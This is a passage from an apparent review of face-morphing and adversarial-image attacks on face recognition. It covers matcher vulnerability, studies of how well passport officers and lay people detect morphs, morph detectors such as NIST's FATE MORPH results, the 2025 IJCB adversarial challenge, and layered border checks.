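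Morphs are also more robust than fine speckle, which a shift of half a pixel can ruin. For SOTAMD morphs with a factor of 0.5, printing and scanning lowered the average success rate from 79.5 to 72.9 percent. For those with a factor of 0.3, it made almost no difference.

The clearest counter-evidence comes from the commercial matcher in the lookalike study. ArcFace accepted 71.1 percent of ordinary morphs with a factor of 0.3 from the lookalike collection, while the commercial matcher accepted 2.3 percent of the same pictures, even though every picture contained both people's features. A weak contribution from the traveller may be enough for one matcher but far too little for another, so a morph can be as unreliable as a perturbation on an unfamiliar matcher.

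The advantage over other attacks also depends on which attacks are compared. Ordinary pixel noise hardly transferred to FaceNet, but the diffusion attack Adv-TGD succeeded in 63 to 96 percent of cases on unfamiliar networks, at an FMR of 1 in 100. At the same FMR, the midpoint images fooled LightCNN in 86.8 percent of cases and the blended ones in 85.7 percent, both within Adv-TGD's range. The morphs had the harder task, because each had to match two people in photographs that its makers hadn't used.

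Adv-TGD probably borrows some of the target's visible features as well, so its results fit the argument about real features. They also fit the simpler explanation that large changes transfer better than small ones. A morph can change every part of the face by any amount, whereas most perturbations have to stay faint. None of these studies compared a morph with a perturbation of the same size, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

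### Whether better matchers accept more morphs

*Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) argues that a morph shows a third identity, neither the accomplice's nor the traveller's, and that a good enough matcher would therefore reject it. But Busch reports that accurate matchers were more vulnerable in NIST's tests. Kari Kanto of Finland's National Police Board told the Frontex meeting that newer algorithms had looked somewhat less vulnerable in his organisation's tests.

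The results for the three matchers in Andrews and colleagues' study don't settle the question. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, LightCNN was slightly more accurate than the other two, accepting 84.4 percent of genuine pairs compared with 83.0 and 81.9 percent. It accepted the most blended images and the fewest generated ones. Such small differences in accuracy can't explain a gap of 29 percentage points on the blended images.

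The geometry can reconcile most of this. If a new picture of a person scores g against his own old photograph, it scores g/√2, or about 0.71g, against a perfect morph of him and an unrelated person. When developers make a matcher better at recognising people despite age and lighting, g rises, and so does the morph's score. A more accurate matcher is therefore more vulnerable to morphs if its threshold stays the same. At a threshold of 0.342, for example, raising g from 0.45 to 0.75 raises the morph's score from 0.32, a rejection, to 0.53, an acceptance.

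But it also gives the operator room to raise the threshold. If genuine travellers score between 0.75 and 0.95, the best morph of two strangers scores at most 0.67, so a threshold of 0.70 would admit every genuine traveller and stop every such morph. If some genuine travellers score as low as 0.60, no threshold can do both. Operators normally set the threshold from the FMR, and a threshold of 0.52 may already limit false matches to one in a million, so the FMR gives them no reason to go as high as 0.70.

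The more alike two people look, the closer a morph of them scores to a genuine photograph. For templates 75 degrees apart, a perfect morph reaches 0.79 times the genuine score, and for twins whose templates are 30 degrees apart it reaches 0.97 times. A matcher that could tell such twins apart would have to keep the templates of all pictures of one person within a few degrees of one another, and with a correspondingly strict threshold it would reject nearly every morph of less similar people. This may be why NIST hopes that morphing will "naturally go away" if developers solve the problem of twins, as Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported in May 2026. The commercial matcher that Ramachandra and colleagues tested in 2023 was still far from solving that problem and accepted every morph of twins.

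## How well people match and detect morphs

A morph that fools every matcher may still have to get past a passport clerk and, at a staffed desk, a border officer. Either can stop the fraud by deciding that the photograph shows someone else (*matching*) or by noticing that it is a blend (*detection*).

### Comparing strangers' faces without any attack

People often make mistakes when matching strangers' faces, even when the photographs are unaltered. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. The officers had ten seconds to compare each student who came to their desk with a photograph on a laptop. They accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6 percent of the genuine ones. This was an easy version of the task because the photographs were only a few days old and the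 researchers had to choose each false one from 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can search for a closer resemblance.

In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs, some taken two years apart. The officers took longer than the students but had a small advantage in only one of four conditions. Overall, participants correctly identified 70.9 percent of same-person pairs and 89.4 percent of different-person pairs. On a standard test with 40 pairs of faces, the officers averaged 79.2 percent and the general population 81.3 percent. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* also found no advantage among officers who check lists of possible matches produced by software.

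*Face matching in a long task* describes one explanation for errors with unfamiliar faces, which is that people compare the two pictures more than the two faces. A viewer who doesn't know the person can't tell which differences come only from light, expression or viewpoint. People are extremely accurate with faces they know. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* adds that people perform worse in long sessions, under time pressure and with realistic identity documents, all of which are normal at a border.

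The officers in Sydney had done the job for more than eight years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. White and colleagues suggest that officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right, so they have little to learn from. But accuracy varied widely between officers, from some who made no mistakes to others who scored below 70 percent on tasks where guessing gives 50.

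### Matching a morph to a person

In 2016, the Italian group that had introduced the attack ran the first large experiment with morphs. The group made 80 morphs and asked 44 border guards and 543 lay people to compare them with ordinary photographs of the contributors. The guards accepted 74.92 percent of the morphs and the lay people accepted 57.55 percent, according to the summary in *Humans Vs. Algorithms* (Makrushin, Neubert and Dittmann, 2019).

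The guards also accepted more genuine photographs than the lay people did, 91.67 percent compared with 87.76 percent, so they were readier to say "same person" in general. That doesn't fully explain why they accepted more morphs, because their acceptance rate was only 17 percentage points lower for morphs than for genuine photographs, while the lay people's was 30 points lower. Makrushin and colleagues consider the rates for morphs too pessimistic, because the comparison photographs closely resembled those used in the blends and lacked the fine detail that reveals blending.

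Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, studied how knowing about morphs affects viewers. In their first experiment, 28 people who had not been told about morphs acted as passport inspectors, comparing a traveller's portrait with a passport photograph. They accepted 91 percent of genuine photographs, 8 percent of strangers' photographs, and 68 percent of morphs that blended the traveller and another person equally.

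When a morph was 70 percent traveller, viewers accepted it at a rate that didn't differ significantly from the rate for genuine photographs. An accomplice who gives his own face more weight in a morph therefore probably runs little extra risk with an unwarned clerk. Robertson and colleagues point out that viewers may have noticed that an image looked manipulated but accepted it because of the likeness.

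In the second experiment, 42 other people first read about morphs, saw examples, and learned to look for signs such as the ghostly outline of another face. They could answer "match", "mismatch" or "morph". Acceptance of the equal blends fell to 21 percent. The experiment introduced the warning and the extra answer together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The extra answer may have helped because viewers in the first experiment had no suitable answer for a photograph that looked similar but odd.

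A simple calculation shows how much this could matter to a smuggler. Suppose that a morph has to get past two viewers who decide independently:

Without a warning: 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 46 percent

With a warning: 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 4 percent

A traveller who borrowed an accomplice's ordinary passport instead of using a morph would have to fool only the border officer, who would accept him about 8 percent of the time. These morphs would have been less effective than that against viewers who had been warned about morphs. But they were crude, with visible shadows that a serious forger would remove.

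Mallick, Parde and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks*, tested matching in a way meant to keep traces of blending from helping participants. Even the same-person pairs contained a blend, made from two photographs of that person. The researchers also cropped the faces, retouched the blends and told the 60 student participants nothing about morphs. They used the area under the curve to measure how accurately the students told same-person pairs from different-person pairs.

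| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with blends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 0.841 | 0.725 |
| Neural network | 1.000 | 0.891 |

Morphs made the task harder for both people and the network, but the network still performed better. The comparison used a measure that doesn't require a threshold, whereas a border gate has to use one set in advance, so we can't infer from this result how many morphs a gate would stop.

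Half of the students were white and half were East Asian. The two groups did equally well on ordinary pairs of white or East Asian faces, but each did worse on morphs of the other group's faces. The evidence for this interaction is fairly weak (p = 0.038), and white and East Asian faces each appeared in only 16 pairs with morphs. If the effect is real, someone using a morph would be more likely to get past an officer who has less experience of faces like theirs.

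### People and software on the same fifteen passports

Makrushin and colleagues compared people with matchers on the same images. They put a border-control simulation on the web, and 477 people had completed it by August 2018. Excluding everyone who knew any of the people pictured left 282 participants, 49 of whom said they already knew something about morphing. A short tutorial showed all participants typical flaws in morphs.

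In the matching task, participants looked at a passport photograph, watched a video of a traveller walking up to the desk, and accepted or rejected the traveller. Six of the 15 passports had genuine photographs and nine had morphs. A commercial matcher from Luxand and one from Dlib, a free programming library, were tested on the same cases. The last column averages the two error rates.

| | Morphs accepted | Genuine travellers rejected | Average error |
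| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 34.65% | 22.70% | 28.7% |
| Luxand, recommended threshold | 0 of 9 | 3 of 6 | 25.0% |
| Dlib, recommended threshold | 6 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 33.3% |
| Luxand, threshold chosen afterwards | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Dlib, threshold chosen afterwards | 1 of 9 | 0 of 6 | 5.6% |

At the recommended thresholds, one matcher did slightly better than people and the other slightly worse, and they made opposite mistakes. Makrushin and colleagues conclude that algorithms have lower error rates than people, but this is true only of the last two rows, where the researchers picked the thresholds after seeing how the matchers had scored these same 15 cases. A border agency can't pick thresholds this way for future travellers.

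The image set is also tiny. A matcher that accepts 28 percent of morphs would still reject nine in a row about one time in 20. Three rejections out of six are compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 percent. Makrushin and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms' results can't be generalised. The human averages look more reliable because they come from 282 people, but everyone saw the same nine morphs, so the large number of participants doesn't make the morphs more representative. Even the two morphs that the paper shows as examples had considerably different rejection rates, about 72 and 55 percent.

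The task also mixed matching with detection. None of the travellers was an ordinary impostor, so every passport that should have been rejected contained a morph. Participants who noticed a sign of morphing, such as a double hairline, could reject the passport without comparing the faces, while the machine matchers could only compare faces.

### Spotting a morph

The same participants had earlier judged 15 other passport photographs without seeing a traveller. On average, they missed 15.41 percent of the ten morphs and mistook about 17.5 percent of the five genuine photographs for morphs. Makrushin and colleagues infer that detection is easier than matching, but the higher resolution of the photographs in the detection task may explain much of the difference. Most of those had between 2.8 and 6.4 million pixels, while the photographs in the matching task had about 0.2 million and the videos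 even fewer.

One of two morph detectors tested on these photographs made no mistakes. The other caught every morph at its recommended setting but accepted only one of the five genuine photographs.

Other experiments found much weaker detection by people. To compare them, we need a measure that doesn't reward viewers for being suspicious, since someone who calls every photograph a morph will never miss one. Psychologists use *sensitivity*, written d′:

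d′ = z(share of morphs called morphs) − z(share of genuine photographs called morphs)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 percent into 0, 69 percent into about 0.5 and 31 percent into about −0.5. A viewer who flags 69 percent of morphs and 31 percent of genuine photographs therefore has a d′ of about 1. A viewer who flags both at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

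*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment, with 103 students and 469 people from more than 40 countries who check identities for a living. Participants saw a suspect photograph beside a trusted one of the same person, and 410 of the professionals also judged single photographs. In *3D Face Morphing Attacks*, Singh and Ramachandra (2022) showed 36 people flat pictures and three-dimensional scans of faces. Makrushin's group ran an earlier experiment in 2017 with photographs printed at passport size.

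The values of d′ in the table are calculated from each experiment's average rates, so they are approximate.

| Experiment | Morphs flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makrushin and colleagues, large images on a screen | 84.6% | 17.5% | 1.95 |
| Earlier experiment by the same group, small prints | 55.4% | 43.6% | 0.30 |
| Godage and colleagues, digital, with a trusted photograph | 60.9% | 36.6% | 0.62 |
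| Godage and colleagues, digital, alone | 61.6% | 45.3% | 0.41 |
| Godage and colleagues, printed and scanned, alone | 67.8% | 60.0% | 0.21 |
| Singh and Ramachandra, flat pictures | 58.3% | 44.2% | 0.36 |
| Singh and Ramachandra, three-dimensional scans | 51.9% | 57.5% | −0.14 |

The first row is the exception. In all the others, people were only a little better than chance, or slightly worse.

### Retouching and training

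Two experiments with almost the same design gave conflicting results on whether people can learn to spot morphs. In *Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018), participants had to pick out the morphs from groups of ten faces, before and after reading some tips. Between the two tests, half of them also practised on pairs of faces with feedback, while the rest did an unrelated task. In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 80 people and new morphs, retouched to remove noticeable flaws.

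Most of the improvement in the 2018 experiment came from reading a few tips. According to Kramer and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 0.56 to 2.69 for people who also practised and from 0.96 to 2.32 for those who only read the tips. For a viewer with no bias towards either answer, this means a rise from 61 to 91 percent correct with practice and from 68 to 88 percent without it.

With the retouched morphs, sensitivity stayed near zero throughout. During practice, people picked the morph out of a pair 51 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent in 2018, and they did no better on the last five pairs than on the first five. Kramer and colleagues had adapted the tips to their own images, advising people to look for smooth skin and irregular hair texture, but the tips didn't help either.

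They attribute the disagreement to the quality of the morphs. The 2018 tips were to look for a second outline around the face or hair, which the 2018 morphs had. Training can evidently teach people to recognise a visible flaw, but a forger who knows the tips will remove it.

Godage and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because retouching made little difference to how often participants missed morphs, even though it removed visible flaws around the eyes and nose. With a trusted photograph for comparison, participants missed 39.1 percent of the raw digital morphs and 35.4 percent of the retouched ones. Without one, they missed 38.4 and 38.8 percent. Perhaps few participants noticed the flaws in images of only 413 × 531 pixels, or knew that they were signs of a morph. Retouching may therefore matter mainly when viewers have learned to look for such flaws.

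Godage and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment in which Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid tested 100 people recruited online. The participants detected morphs with 58.3 percent accuracy, and training raised this only to 59.2 percent.

### Small pictures and printed ones

The two experiments by Makrushin's group suggest that people miss far fewer morphs when the pictures are larger. They missed 44.6 percent on prints of 35 × 45 millimetres and 15.4 percent on large digital images. Picture size may not explain the whole difference, because participants in the later experiment had taken a tutorial and the researchers had deliberately included some morphs with obvious flaws. Makrushin and colleagues still suggest that good results with large images could justify storing high-resolution photographs on passport chips.

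When Godage and colleagues' participants judged photographs on their own, they missed 32 percent of printed and scanned morphs, compared with 38 percent of digital ones. But they also called 60 percent of genuine printed and scanned photographs morphs, compared with 45 percent of genuine digital ones. They seem to have become more suspicious of printed and scanned photographs without becoming better at telling morphs from genuine images.

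The choice of trusted photograph may matter too. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for men's faces and 10 for women's when the trusted photograph was taken by a border gate's camera instead of in a studio. This fits Makrushin and colleagues' complaint about the 2016 experiment, because the studio portraits resembled those used to make the morphs, while the gate photographs were taken on another day. However, the statistical tests give mixed results, and Godage and colleagues conclude that gate photographs offer no real advantage.

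### How many of the pictures are morphs

Experiments show participants far more morphs than any clerk will see. In the study by Godage and colleagues, professionals judged 180 photographs without a second image for comparison, and 120 of them were morphs. The professionals' average score was 59.0 percent, but calling every photograph a morph would have scored 66.7 percent. The lowest score was 33.3 percent, the same as calling every photograph genuine.

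The imbalance seems to have been even greater in the test with a trusted photograph. The paper's breakdown lists 384 comparisons that include a morph and 16 that don't, so answering "morph" every time would have scored 96 percent. The average score was 64.1 percent, and individual scores ranged from 19.75 to 99.5 percent. A viewer who rarely answered "morph" could score as low as 19.75 percent, but someone guessing at random on 400 comparisons would be very unlikely to. The paper defines accuracy as the average of the success rates on morphs and on genuine photographs, which would correct for the imbalance, but the individual scores look like simple percentages of correct answers.

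Godage and colleagues conclude that people get better at detecting morphs by seeing many of them, because average accuracy rose over the four sets of 100 comparisons, from 57.5 to 63.0, 66.4 and 69.5 percent. But participants could see their score after each set and may have worked out that most of the pictures were morphs. They also saw the same 48 people repeatedly, in several versions of each picture. The false alarm rate in each set could show whether participants were learning or just growing more suspicious, but 16 genuine comparisons are too few to measure it.

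At a passport office, the main problem would be false alarms. Suppose that one application in 10,000 contains a morph, and that a clerk flags 84.6 percent of morphs and 17.5 percent of genuine photographs, the best rates in the table above. Out of a million applications, she would flag about 85 of the 100 morphs and about 175,000 honest applicants, or some 2,000 honest people for each morph she caught. No office could handle that many false alarms, so she would have to flag far fewer photographs and would then miss more morphs.

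### Generated and three-dimensional morphs

The morphs discussed so far were all blends of photographs. The researchers who introduced the morph generator MIPGAN tested people on both blended and generated morphs, and Godage and colleagues report that participants found the blended ones harder to detect. This fits with image generators at the time, which often left distortions of their own, but it is little evidence of how well people detect morphs from newer systems. EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026), a project page, describes diffusion-based methods that produce photorealistic composites with few visible flaws, but the human results it cites come from Godage and colleagues, who used blends.

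Singh and Ramachandra tested whether depth helps people detect morphs. They blended three-dimensional scans of pairs of faces and let viewers rotate and enlarge the results. Viewers correctly identified 51.9 percent of the morphed scans and 42.5 percent of the genuine ones, so they were more likely to call a scan a morph when it was genuine.

Singh and Ramachandra suggest that the morphs were of high quality and that people don't know what flaws to look for in a scan. Any scanned face may also look artificial to someone who rarely sees one. The people in these scans had their eyes closed to avoid reflections from the scanner, which removed the most useful clue. Successful participants in the web experiment by Makrushin and colleagues most often said that flaws in the eyes had given a morph away.

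### Who is good at it

Accuracy at detecting morphs varies by profession. In Godage and colleagues' test with a trusted photograph, specialists in comparing faces averaged 72.6 percent, case handlers for passports and visas 63.5 percent, first-line document examiners 60.8 percent and students 56.9 percent. The specialists' lead over other professions was statistically significant, and they also came first when judging photographs on their own. But because nearly all the comparisons contained a morph, the specialists may have scored higher partly because they were more suspicious.

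The 64.7 percent figure for border guards is less certain. The paper gives the same results in both tests for border guards and for 84 people with other jobs, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

Longer training in comparing faces didn't bring steady improvement. With single photographs, people with six to 12 months of training averaged 62.5 percent, and those with more than five years averaged 56.9 percent. Godage and colleagues say the groups don't differ significantly, although their reported p-value of 0.018 would usually count as significant. The training covered faces or documents in general, and the researchers know of no comprehensive programme for detecting morphs.

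Experience with morphs themselves may be more useful. In the MIPGAN experiment, 14 people who were very familiar with morphing scored 97.1 percent without a trusted photograph. The 42 others scored 79.2 percent, less than the 83 percent they would have scored by always answering "morph", since 75 of the 90 images were morphs. In the web experiment, people who already knew about morphing caught 88.8 percent of morphs and the others caught 83.7 percent, but both groups scored 67 percent on the hardest morph.

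Detection varies most between individuals. The 42 people whom Robertson and colleagues warned about morphs in 2017 each labelled between 14 and 100 percent of the equal blends "morph". Some who matched ordinary faces perfectly were very poor at detecting morphs. Morph detection was unrelated to how well people recognised that two photographs showed the same person, but it correlated with how well they noticed that two photographs showed different people (a correlation of 0.36). *Individual differences in face perception and person recognition* reports a similar link in the 2018 training study. A passport office could therefore choose staff partly by how well they tell different people apart, but this correlation accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation, so testing candidates directly on morphs would be better.

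## What detectors, second matchers and human review add

An examiner alone misses many morphs, and a matcher alone accepts several kinds of false image. A passport office or bank can use both, or it can add a second matcher or a detector that looks for signs of manipulation. The benefit depends on how often two checks fail on the same images:

share of attacks that beat both = share that beat the first × share of those that also beat the second

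Suppose each of two checks misses 10 percent of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 10 percent of the attacks that got past the first, so 1 percent get past both. If half of the images that get past the first check also get past the second, the figure is 5 percent. If both checks miss the same images, the figure stays at 10 percent, and the second check adds only false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 1 percent of honest users, the two together reject between 1 and 2 percent.

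This assumes that the operator turns away anyone whom either check rejects. Many border gates work differently, because an officer takes over only when the gate refuses a traveller. An impostor then has two chances. If the gate accepts 10 percent of impostors and the officer accepts 10 percent of the rest, 19 percent get through:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19

### A second matcher or an examiner

The lookalike study by Ramachandra and colleagues gives some idea of how two matchers' errors overlap. For equal blends of people who weren't lookalikes, ArcFace accepted 80.2 percent of the morphs and a commercial matcher accepted 60.5 percent. If their errors were independent, 48.5 percent would get past both, and 48.3 percent did. The errors were therefore close to independent, but nearly half of the morphs still got past both because each matcher was weak on its own. For morphs of lookalikes that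 favoured one of the two people, adding the second matcher lowered the success rate only from 90.6 to 84.4 percent.

An examiner helps much more against faint perturbations than against morphs if she compares the altered photograph with one of the victim. In a 2017 experiment by Robertson and colleagues, unwarned viewers accepted 8 percent of strangers' photographs and 68 percent of equal blends of two faces. A perturbation that always fooled the matcher would therefore beat both checks about 8 percent of the time. A morph that fooled the matcher 80 percent of the time would beat both about 54 percent of the time if the errors were independent. The real figure for morphs is probably higher, because a morph of two similar people is more likely to fool both the matcher and the examiner.

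### The 2025 challenge on adversarial images

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). The competition tested whether detectors could tell altered portraits from clean ones and whether matchers kept working on altered portraits. The organisers computed the perturbations on ArcFace and tested them on the teams' own systems, so the attacks had to transfer from ArcFace to those systems.

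Teams could train on clean celebrity portraits and on altered versions made with ten attack methods. The final test used sharper photographs, similar to those in visa applications, with 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. It included four attacks, three of which the teams had not received for training:

- SI-FGSM is a variant of the iterated gradient method that averages over several scaled copies of the image.
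- PI-FGSM, the one attack that was also in the training set, applies the noise in patches.
- A grid attack draws black lines across the face.
- A bit attack changes the leading binary digit of colour values. That digit is worth 128 of the 255 levels, so the damage is obvious.

The organisers used all four for evasion, but only SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM for impersonation.

| Detector | Attack images missed | Clean images flagged |
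| --- | --- | --- |
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

BioLab's first entry, which won, was a small network with filters suited to fine detail. BioLab trained it to identify which of the ten attacks had produced an image. The network added up its scores for the ten attacks to determine whether the image was altered.

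The winner may not be the best choice for a bank. The published scores imply that about a third of the test images were attacks, a far higher share than any service would receive. If one upload in 10,000 were an attack, a million uploads would include 100 attacks. The winner would catch practically all of them but also flag nearly 35,000 honest customers. Team-Roma's detector would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 4,300 honest customers, which would be much easier for a small review team to handle.

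### Faint noise and plainly visible lines

The next table gives attack success rates in percent for three of the four matchers in the competition. The fourth was Gradient Ascent's second entry, which had almost the same results as its first. The *equal error rate* in the top row is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate (FMR) equals the false non-match rate.

| | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
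| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal error rate, clean photographs | 4.11 | 12.90 | 39.24 |
| Evasion, grid | 71.09 | 73.15 | 53.83 |
| Evasion, bits | 81.75 | 99.95 | 94.98 |
| Evasion, PI-FGSM | 40.63 | 27.57 | 41.15 |
| Evasion, SI-FGSM | 14.00 | 20.81 | 41.30 |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84 | 13.87 | 46.82 |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10 | 10.86 | 47.08 |

Team-Roma won with FaceNet and a simple defence of slightly blurring each photograph before matching. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, so an increase of eight levels in one pixel and a decrease of eight in the next cancel out. Noise that shifts a whole patch in the same direction survives better, which may be why PI-FGSM succeeded at impersonation three times as often as SI-FGSM. Gradient Ascent used a more elaborate network to restore the image before matching and did worse overall. SaeidUCC trained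 its matcher on attacked images, but the matcher performed poorly even on clean photographs.

Most of the matches counted in the 6.10 percent rate may be accidental. Tremoço and colleagues don't give the threshold they used to calculate their success rates. If it was near the point of equal error, Team-Roma's matcher would have accepted about 4 percent of different-person pairs without any attack. Gradient Ascent's rate for the same attack was lower than its equal error rate on clean photographs.

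All three matchers failed on more than half of the images with visible damage. All three must also have failed on at least 76 percent of the bit-attack images. Team-Roma's matcher recognised 18.25 percent of those images, SaeidUCC's 5.02 percent and Gradient Ascent's 0.05 percent, so together they recognised at most about 23 percent. A passport office that searched for duplicate applicants with three such matchers would gain little from the second and third.

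Some detectors also did worse on the grid. Team-Roma's had an area under the curve of 0.989 over all attacks but only 0.773 on the grid, while BioLab's and Polish Samurai's stayed above 0.93. These networks had learned to detect fine computed noise, and a grid of black lines contains none. An examiner would reject such a photograph at a glance, and a basic check of photo quality could too. The examiner and the detector therefore make nearly independent errors here, because each is good at catching attacks that the other often misses.

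Visible damage of this sort is useful only for evasion, and only where nobody looks at the picture. This supports the earlier point that crude damage can prevent a match but can't produce one with a chosen victim. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion hurt every team's performance more than impersonation did. For the two attack methods used for both purposes, this was true of the Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent matchers, but SaeidUCC's matcher did slightly worse against impersonation.

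The defences did well against faint noise, but the attacks tested were not designed to get past a blur or a detector. An attacker who expects a blur can include it in the optimisation, as Parlayıcı and colleagues did with alignment. The test also contained no morphs, generated faces or diffusion edits, which can look natural to an examiner and may lack the fine noise that the detectors had learned to find.

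### Software that detects morphs

Morph detectors come in two kinds. A *single-image* detector checks only the suspect photograph for traces of blending or generation. A *differential* detector also uses a trusted photograph of the person presenting the document, such as one a gate camera has just taken.

NIST, which has tested morph detectors since 2018, summarised their performance in August 2025. The best single-image detectors can catch up to 100 percent of morphs while flagging 1 percent of genuine photographs, if they were trained on examples from the software that made the morphs. On morphs from unfamiliar software, their detection rate can fall well below 40 percent. The best differential detectors caught between 72 and 90 percent, depending on the morphing software.

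According to Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, differential detectors are more consistent because developers usually build them on face-recognition technology, so they compare identities instead of looking for the flaws left by one morphing program. As calculated earlier, a traveller whose own pictures normally score 0.8 against each other scores only about 0.57 against a morph that blends him equally with an unrelated person. That may be enough to open the gate, but it is suspiciously low for a genuine match.

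A genuine photograph can also score 0.57 if the traveller has aged or the camera is poor, which limits what any differential detector can achieve. Morphs of twins should be especially hard for such a detector to catch, because they score almost as high as genuine photographs. A differential detector may therefore miss the same morphs as the matcher it is meant to support. A single-image detector uses different evidence, so its errors are more likely to be independent of the matcher's.

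Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana tried to make single-image detectors less dependent on known morphing software, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. The team trained a detector, SelfMAD, on images with the kinds of traces morphing leaves, without making any morphs. They say this helped it detect unfamiliar and high-quality morphs.

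According to the EINSTEIN Consortium's project page, automated systems significantly outperform people at detecting morphs. The sensitivity measure used for people, d′, allows a rough comparison. A differential detector that catches 72 percent of morphs and flags 1 percent of genuine photographs has a d′ of about 2.9, while people with a trusted photograph in the study by Godage and colleagues had a d′ of about 0.6. The images were different, but the gap is very large. Even a single-image detector that caught only 20 percent of unfamiliar morphs would have a d′ of about 1.5 at the same false alarm rate, which is higher than people managed in most experiments.

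The lower figure for differential detection was still current in May 2026. According to Biometric Update, Mei Ngan of NIST cited a leading detector that caught roughly 72 percent of morphs at one false alarm in 100. She suggested that agencies could first run such software in the background and check afterwards whether the flagged photographs were morphs. By her figures, leading matchers had come to make markedly fewer errors on ordinary photographs over seven years, but their resistance to morphs had improved little, if at all.

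A false alarm rate of one in 100 is still high for a passport office. In the earlier example of a million applications with 100 morphs, the detector would catch 72 morphs and flag about 10,000 genuine photographs, or nearly 140 for each morph caught. The summary table on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, last updated in January 2026, uses a stricter setting of three false alarms in 1,000. That would cut the false alarms to about 3,000, but the detector would also miss more morphs.

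### Setting the alarm and following it up

Ngan and Grother recommend choosing the detector's setting according to the risk and the number of staff available. A passport office that expects few morphs can set the detector to raise no more alarms a day than its reviewers can investigate. A service that enrols people remotely can use a more sensitive setting if it can send the applicants it flags to an office.

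Automated gates are harder because the detector's false alarms add to the matcher's false rejections. Ngan and Grother suggest that an agency could make the matcher slightly less strict to offset this, though it would then accept more impostors. That could undo some of the detector's benefit. The weak morph from the earlier calculation, which scored 0.32 with the traveller, fails at a threshold of 0.342 but would pass at 0.30, leaving only the detector to stop it. Ngan and Grother also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that take applicants' photographs in person.

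When a detector flags a traveller's passport photograph, staff must work out whether the cause is a morph, an old photograph or a bad camera. Ngan and Grother suggest sending the traveller to a secondary inspection if possible. Staff there examine the passport photograph for flaws and compare it with the gate picture, looking for scars, moles or ear details that appear in only one of them. If they have a single-image detector, they also run it on the passport photograph. They then take a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller and compare the match scores between the three pictures. Suppose the passport photograph scores 0.50 with the gate picture and 0.55 with the new one, while the gate picture and the new one score 0.90 with each other. The gate camera can't be the main problem, because the better picture barely raised the score. If the passport is only a year old, ageing is also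 unlikely, and a morph becomes more plausible.

Some passports also contain fingerprints or iris images, which offices usually collect in person. A morph doesn't help a traveller whose fingerprints don't match the accomplice's, so these checks should fail on quite different cases from a face matcher.

The file of an uploaded photograph may record which program edited it, though a careful forger would remove that record. The office can also compare the picture with the applicant's earlier passport photographs or search its whole database. In a renewal, a genuine photograph should score very high against the applicant's old ones, while a morph should score lower. In a first application, a database search may find the morph's other contributor, who already has a passport.

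Ngan and Grother's example of layered checks consists of a database search, a comparison with earlier photographs, and both kinds of morph detection. Warnings from all four are weaker evidence than four independent warnings would be, because three of the checks rely on comparing faces, and an unusual but genuine photograph could set off all three.

### Taking the photograph at the office

An agency can avoid much of this work by not accepting photographs from applicants. In NIST's August 2025 announcement, Ngan called this the most effective defence against morphs. If trained staff take the picture and send it directly to the agency, the applicant has no file to blend or perturb. The agency could authorise photographers in town halls or post offices so that people don't have to travel far.

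A photo booth or a secure phone app can replace the member of staff, but Ngan and Grother consider both less trustworthy. A booth has to prevent uploads and tampering, and detect when someone holds up a tablet showing a morph to the camera. An app also has to detect injected video.

Live capture protects only new photographs. Passports already in circulation keep their pictures until they expire, and a border agency cannot control how other countries enrol their citizens. Live capture also does not stop a lookalike from using someone else's passport, since that fraud requires no altered photograph.

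### When an examiner and a matcher work together

The best-known evidence that people and matchers can complement each other comes from ordinary photographs. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested professional examiners, other groups of people and four neural networks on the same 20 difficult pairs of faces. The people rated how strongly each pair appeared to show one person or two. The researchers then averaged different people's ratings, or combined one person's ratings with a network's scores.

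The newest network scored above the median examiner. One examiner combined with that network was more accurate than two examiners combined. This suggests that the examiner and the network made different mistakes, so averaging cancelled some of them.

Averaging the examiner's and matcher's ratings is less suitable against an attack, because the attacker can choose images on which the matcher is both wrong and confident. On a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same), an examiner might rate a perturbed photograph −3 while the matcher rates it +3. The average is 0, or undecided, even though the examiner is right. If the operator requires both to accept, the examiner's rejection stops the attack, but honest applicants will also be rejected more often.

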